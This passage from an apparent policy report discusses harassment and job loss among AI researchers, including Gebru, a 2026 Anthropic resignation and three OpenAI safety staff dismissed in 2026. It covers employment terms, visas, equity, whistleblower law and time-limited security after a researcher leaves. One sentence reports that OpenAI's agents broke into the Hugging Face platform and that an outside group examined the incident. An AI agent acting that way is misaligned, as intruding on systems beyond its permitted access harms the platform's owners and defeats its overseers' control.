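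*Men in tech are harassing Black female computer scientist* (Goforth, 2021) reports that Lissack posted roughly 2,000 times in about a month, nearly always about the dispute. Twitter later suspended his account. He told Goforth that he only wanted to show that the paper was poor science. Domingos said that Gebru and her supporters had attacked and defamed him, and he denied running a fake account. Criticising the paper, even harshly, was legitimate, but the racist messages were abuse, and Lissack's 2,000 posts are hard to explain as a review of one paper.

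Gebru blamed Dean for staying silent for months although people had tagged him in many of the posts. Nobody can show that a statement from him would have stopped the harassers, especially the anonymous ones. But Google had already taken a side in public, and Domingos repeatedly insisted, as Google did, that she had resigned. The company could easily have asked people to leave her alone without changing its position on the paper or her exit.

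Gebru had plenty of public support. Members of Congress demanded an explanation from Google, and some researchers refused its sponsorship money. But AIWI knows of no legal support for her, and none of these supporters was responsible for saving evidence or assessing threats.

Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, in February 2021. It accused her of breaking its code of conduct, allegedly by downloading her emails outside the company. She said she was looking for files about Gebru's dismissal. There seems to be no record of a comparable online campaign against Mitchell, although the harassers also targeted people who defended Gebru.

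Her dismissal complicates the usual advice to save everything. An employee under attack can safely keep screenshots of strangers' posts, but if she copies internal emails to prove her employer treated her badly, she may give it a reason to fire her. She should ask her own lawyer before copying them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, the colleague whose warning Hubinger and Marks endorsed in September 2026, had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

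No harassment of Coxon is documented. Huamani's report mentions none, and Senator Bernie Sanders and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. But an audience of 100 million people is a risk in itself. If one in a million had sent him a threat, he would have received 100, with no employer screening his messages.

The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the City Council on 5 October at the request of its Speaker, alongside representatives of large AI companies. Those representatives could rely on their employers for security and a briefing. It is not publicly known who, if anyone, provided either for Coxon.

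His case differs from Gebru's because he chose when to leave and what to say. Someone in his position can delete old posts, opt out of data brokers and warn relatives before announcing anything. Much of this needs to start well before the day of the resignation, since removing a home address can take months.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined the incident.

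OpenAI first said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers handled sensitive information outside company procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later it defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust" and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

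Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies. They write that Korbak tried to follow policies that were still being developed during the investigation. They say Balesni talked to his managers about his contacts with outsiders and removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also deny leaking information about a new model to the press.

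Wang says she was given access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers' account is specific, but it comes from people defending their reputations, and OpenAI may know of conduct that they do not mention. OpenAI's account is vague. The company may have reasons to withhold details, such as other employees' privacy or a possible lawsuit, but Korbak says it did not give him details in writing either.

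No harassment by outsiders is documented in this case. Korbak and colleagues complain of rumours and of being unexpectedly "thrown into the spotlight", and Wang has said people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. Rumours among colleagues can damage a career, but they fall outside this report's definition of an online attack.

If an attack did begin, a stranger who wanted to smear them could quote OpenAI's own statement that they had broken its trust. The communications staff who might have helped them reply were now answering reporters on the company's behalf. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

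### What ends with the job

Suppose Nora Feld's lab dislikes her podcast and dismisses her on Friday, two days after someone published her home address. Her address is still online, but she has lost the company laptop with her saved evidence, the mailbox that IT was filtering and the colleagues who were reading her messages for her. She may not know whether the security team is still looking for the person who suggested visiting her.

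Her job was probably at-will, the usual US arrangement in which either side can end it at any time for any lawful reason. Unlawful reasons include discrimination and retaliation for protected whistleblowing. An employer can usually dismiss someone because it no longer wants them to represent it.

A tenured professor is much harder to dismiss. Under the AAUP's standards, the university has to show adequate cause, normally at a hearing before other academics. The AAUP also recommends at least a year's salary for a dismissed professor unless the case involves moral turpitude. Universities can break these rules. Texas State fired Thomas Alter although he had tenure. Many academics don't have tenure.

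The comparison below describes typical US arrangements, and individual contracts can be better or worse.

| | Tenured professor | Staff reporter | Freelancer | At-will lab employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the job ends | Usually after a hearing | For just cause under many union contracts; otherwise at will | The editor stops commissioning | Often the same day |
| Guards | Campus protection lasts while she works there | End with the job | Rarely had any | Office protection ends; help at home is up to the lab |
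| Lawyers for past work | The university may keep defending it | The publisher often defends the story | Depends on the contract | California's reimbursement duty still covers past work |
| Communications help | Lasts during the case, but the university may oppose her | Ends, though the paper may defend the story | Little or none | Ends |
| Income | Usually continues during the hearing | Severance if the contract provides it | Stops | Stops, unless the lab offers severance |

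The professor's main advantage is time. She keeps her salary and work email during a three-month hearing, unless the university suspends her, and many attacks will have died down by the end of it. Feld would have no salary or IT department during the worst week of the attack on her.

US law generally lets a dismissed employee stay on her employer's health plan for up to 18 months, but she normally has to pay the full premium. If she was seeing a counsellor through a staff assistance scheme, those sessions may stop.

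### Visas, shares and exit agreements

Some lab researchers' right to stay in the country also depends on their job. In the US, a worker on an H-1B or O-1 visa, both common for skilled staff, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. If the employer ends the job early, it must offer to pay the worker's reasonable travel costs home, but it doesn't have to if the worker resigns.

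Sixty days is a short time to find a new job when searching for someone's name brings up a smear. She may need to interview widely while a security adviser would tell her to stay out of view. A lab could keep her on paid leave for a few months before the job formally ends, which usually delays the start of the 60 days. The lab would need an immigration lawyer to check that the leave counted as employment.

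Money also affects whether a researcher feels free to leave or speak. Labs pay partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee earns them gradually, often over four years. If Feld received a hypothetical grant worth $1.2 million and left after 30 months, she would keep $750,000 and lose $450,000. Real losses can also be large. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his stock options would have vested two months later.

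Vested shares may not help in an emergency, because employees of a private company usually need its permission to sell. A researcher can be a millionaire on paper and still be unable to pay for two weeks of guards. This is less of a problem at a listed company once any initial ban on selling has ended.

OpenAI once went further and threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned. In May 2024 Vox reported that they could lose this vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

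Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, told former staff it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from any non-disparagement clause they had already signed, unless it was mutual. Their confidentiality duties remained. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some exit agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

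A one-sided clause like OpenAI's old one would have been dangerous for someone under attack. The company could describe her departure as it liked, strangers could repeat its version, and she could not contradict them without risking her savings. Without the clause, she can argue back, but confidentiality still limits the evidence she can use. Korbak and his colleagues could publish their own detailed account of the dismissals, but they could not safely publish the internal messages that might prove it.

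A mutual non-disparagement clause can help the target, because it also stops the company from disparaging her. Feld might accept one in return for six months of guards and data removal, as long as it left her free to report dangers and answer false claims. In California, an employer that offers a separation agreement must generally give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and Feld should use that time.

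### What whistleblower law can stop

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main whistleblower law written for frontier labs. It protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many safety staff. A lab may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act itself. The law sets a high bar for catastrophic risk, roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

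The law also protects a report only if it goes to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large labs must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

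That list does not include posts on X or conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR, so SB 53 probably would not have covered Coxon's public warning. It might not cover Korbak's messages to METR, even if they caused his dismissal, although a report he made to a manager could qualify. Feld's podcast would fail both requirements, because she was speaking to the public and her subject was emotional dependence, not a catastrophe. California's older whistleblower law covers any reasonably suspected breach of the law, but it too mainly protects reports to officials or inside the company.

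A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people by covering contractors as well as employees. It would cover reports to Congress as well as to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

OpenAI has its own policy on raising concerns, published in 2024, which forbids retaliation. NPR reports that an unnamed research leader there wrote after the October dismissals, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Such a policy helps an employee whose manager ignores her, but it is less useful when the company says it dismissed her for another reason, because the company usually decides whether that is true unless she goes to court.

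These laws regulate employers and don't forbid strangers to insult or threaten a whistleblower. They let an employee claim lost wages or her job back, but she often gets them only years later. If a lab withdrew an employee's guard because she had gone to the attorney general, though, a court might well treat that as retaliation.

The legal route can also reduce abuse, because a confidential report to the attorney general does not put a researcher's name in front of 100 million people. Coxon's public warning drew far more attention to the danger than a private report would have, and he may have thought that worth the risk. Someone who wants an investigation more than publicity can get legal protection and attract less public attention by reporting privately first.

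### Help that does not depend on the employer

AIWI offers people inside AI companies confidential, anonymous advice and can refer them to lawyers who work for free. Its advisers have no duty to the lab, so an employee can ask them whether her employer's offer is fair. The Signals Network, a charity for whistleblowers, gives some clients psychological care and personal security as well as legal help, which makes it more useful against outside attackers.

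Both organisations exist for whistleblowers. Feld, whom strangers attacked for an opinion about chatbots, might not count as one, and an employee attacked for *defending* her lab would be even less likely to. AI researchers seem to have no equivalent of the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, which helps scientists whether or not they have a complaint about their employer. A similar fund for AI researchers could take donations from labs, provided the labs had no say in which cases it accepted.

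Unions can also negotiate protection against dismissal. The NewsGuild, which represents many American journalists, negotiates contracts that often require just cause for dismissal and let an independent arbitrator decide whether the employer had it. Lab staff have little such protection. The Alphabet Workers Union, which started a month after Gebru left Google, can campaign for its members but has no contract covering Google's staff as a whole.

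US labour law also protects many private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Several researchers who jointly asked for protection at home after a colleague's address appeared online would probably qualify. Managers, including some senior safety staff, generally would not.

Professional bodies have less power over private companies than over universities. The AAUP can investigate a university and publicly censure it, and academics considering a job there may take notice. The Association for Computing Machinery has a code of ethics, but it does not negotiate with employers or provide home security. Conferences and research groups can put pressure on a company by refusing its money, as some did with Google after Gebru's departure. Google lost some goodwill as a result, but the refusals did not take any abusive accounts offline.

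A targeted researcher may therefore need outside help from a lawyer for the dispute, friends to read the hostile messages for her, a service that removes personal information from websites, and the police if someone comes to her home. It would be sensible to choose the first three while she still has a job, and to keep all the numbers somewhere other than her work phone.

### How long should protection last?

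Labs can reasonably reply that they cannot promise to protect everyone who has ever worked for them. Former employees take other jobs, start political campaigns and get into disputes of their own, and after a few years nobody can tell whether a threat stems from their old job or from something they have done since. The company also has no control over what they say, and it would be odd if Anthropic, for example, had to pay for the security of a former employee who spent ten years publicly denouncing it.

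But this argument applies only to unlimited protection, so employers could still protect former staff for a fixed period. Harassers targeted Gebru within days of her leaving Google, and the worst attack on Roth began about a month after he left Twitter. Strangers attacked both of them over things that had happened at work. If protection ends on the last working day, people lose it when they may need it most.

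When Sheryl Sandberg stepped down as Meta's chief operating officer in 2022, the company agreed to pay for her personal security from October 2022 to June 2023 because of continuing threats. This is a precedent for time-limited protection after a job ends, although Sandberg had not left Meta completely because she stayed on its board.

Covering ordinary safety staff would probably be cheap. If a lab had 300 of them, 30 left each year, and its promise lasted two years, it would cover about 60 former employees at any time. The most expensive removal service mentioned earlier would cost $15,000 a year for all of them. If 3% received a serious threat, guarding about two people for two weeks each would cost another $15,000 at ordinary guards' wages. Even with 20 such cases, the total would be about $163,000, or 6% of what Anthropic spent on Dario Amodei's security in 2025, using the figure Dina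 checked. These are rough guesses, and trained bodyguards or a long hotel stay would raise the cost considerably.

A lab could promise two years of data removal, threat assessment and emergency security to anyone who leaves, for threats connected with their work there or with how they left. It could extend the period while a known person was still threatening them. The wording of the promise would matter more than its price. It should cover people the lab dismisses, because an attacker who has their address is a danger regardless of why the job ended. It also should not depend on their staying silent about the company, or it would work much like OpenAI's old exit agreement.

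An outside security firm, paid in advance by the lab, should decide who needs help. A researcher who has just accused her employer of recklessness may not want its security team to know where she is staying, particularly if the same team watches activists and possible insider threats. The firm could charge for its work without telling the lab her address. It could also keep helping her if the lab were sold to an owner who disliked her.
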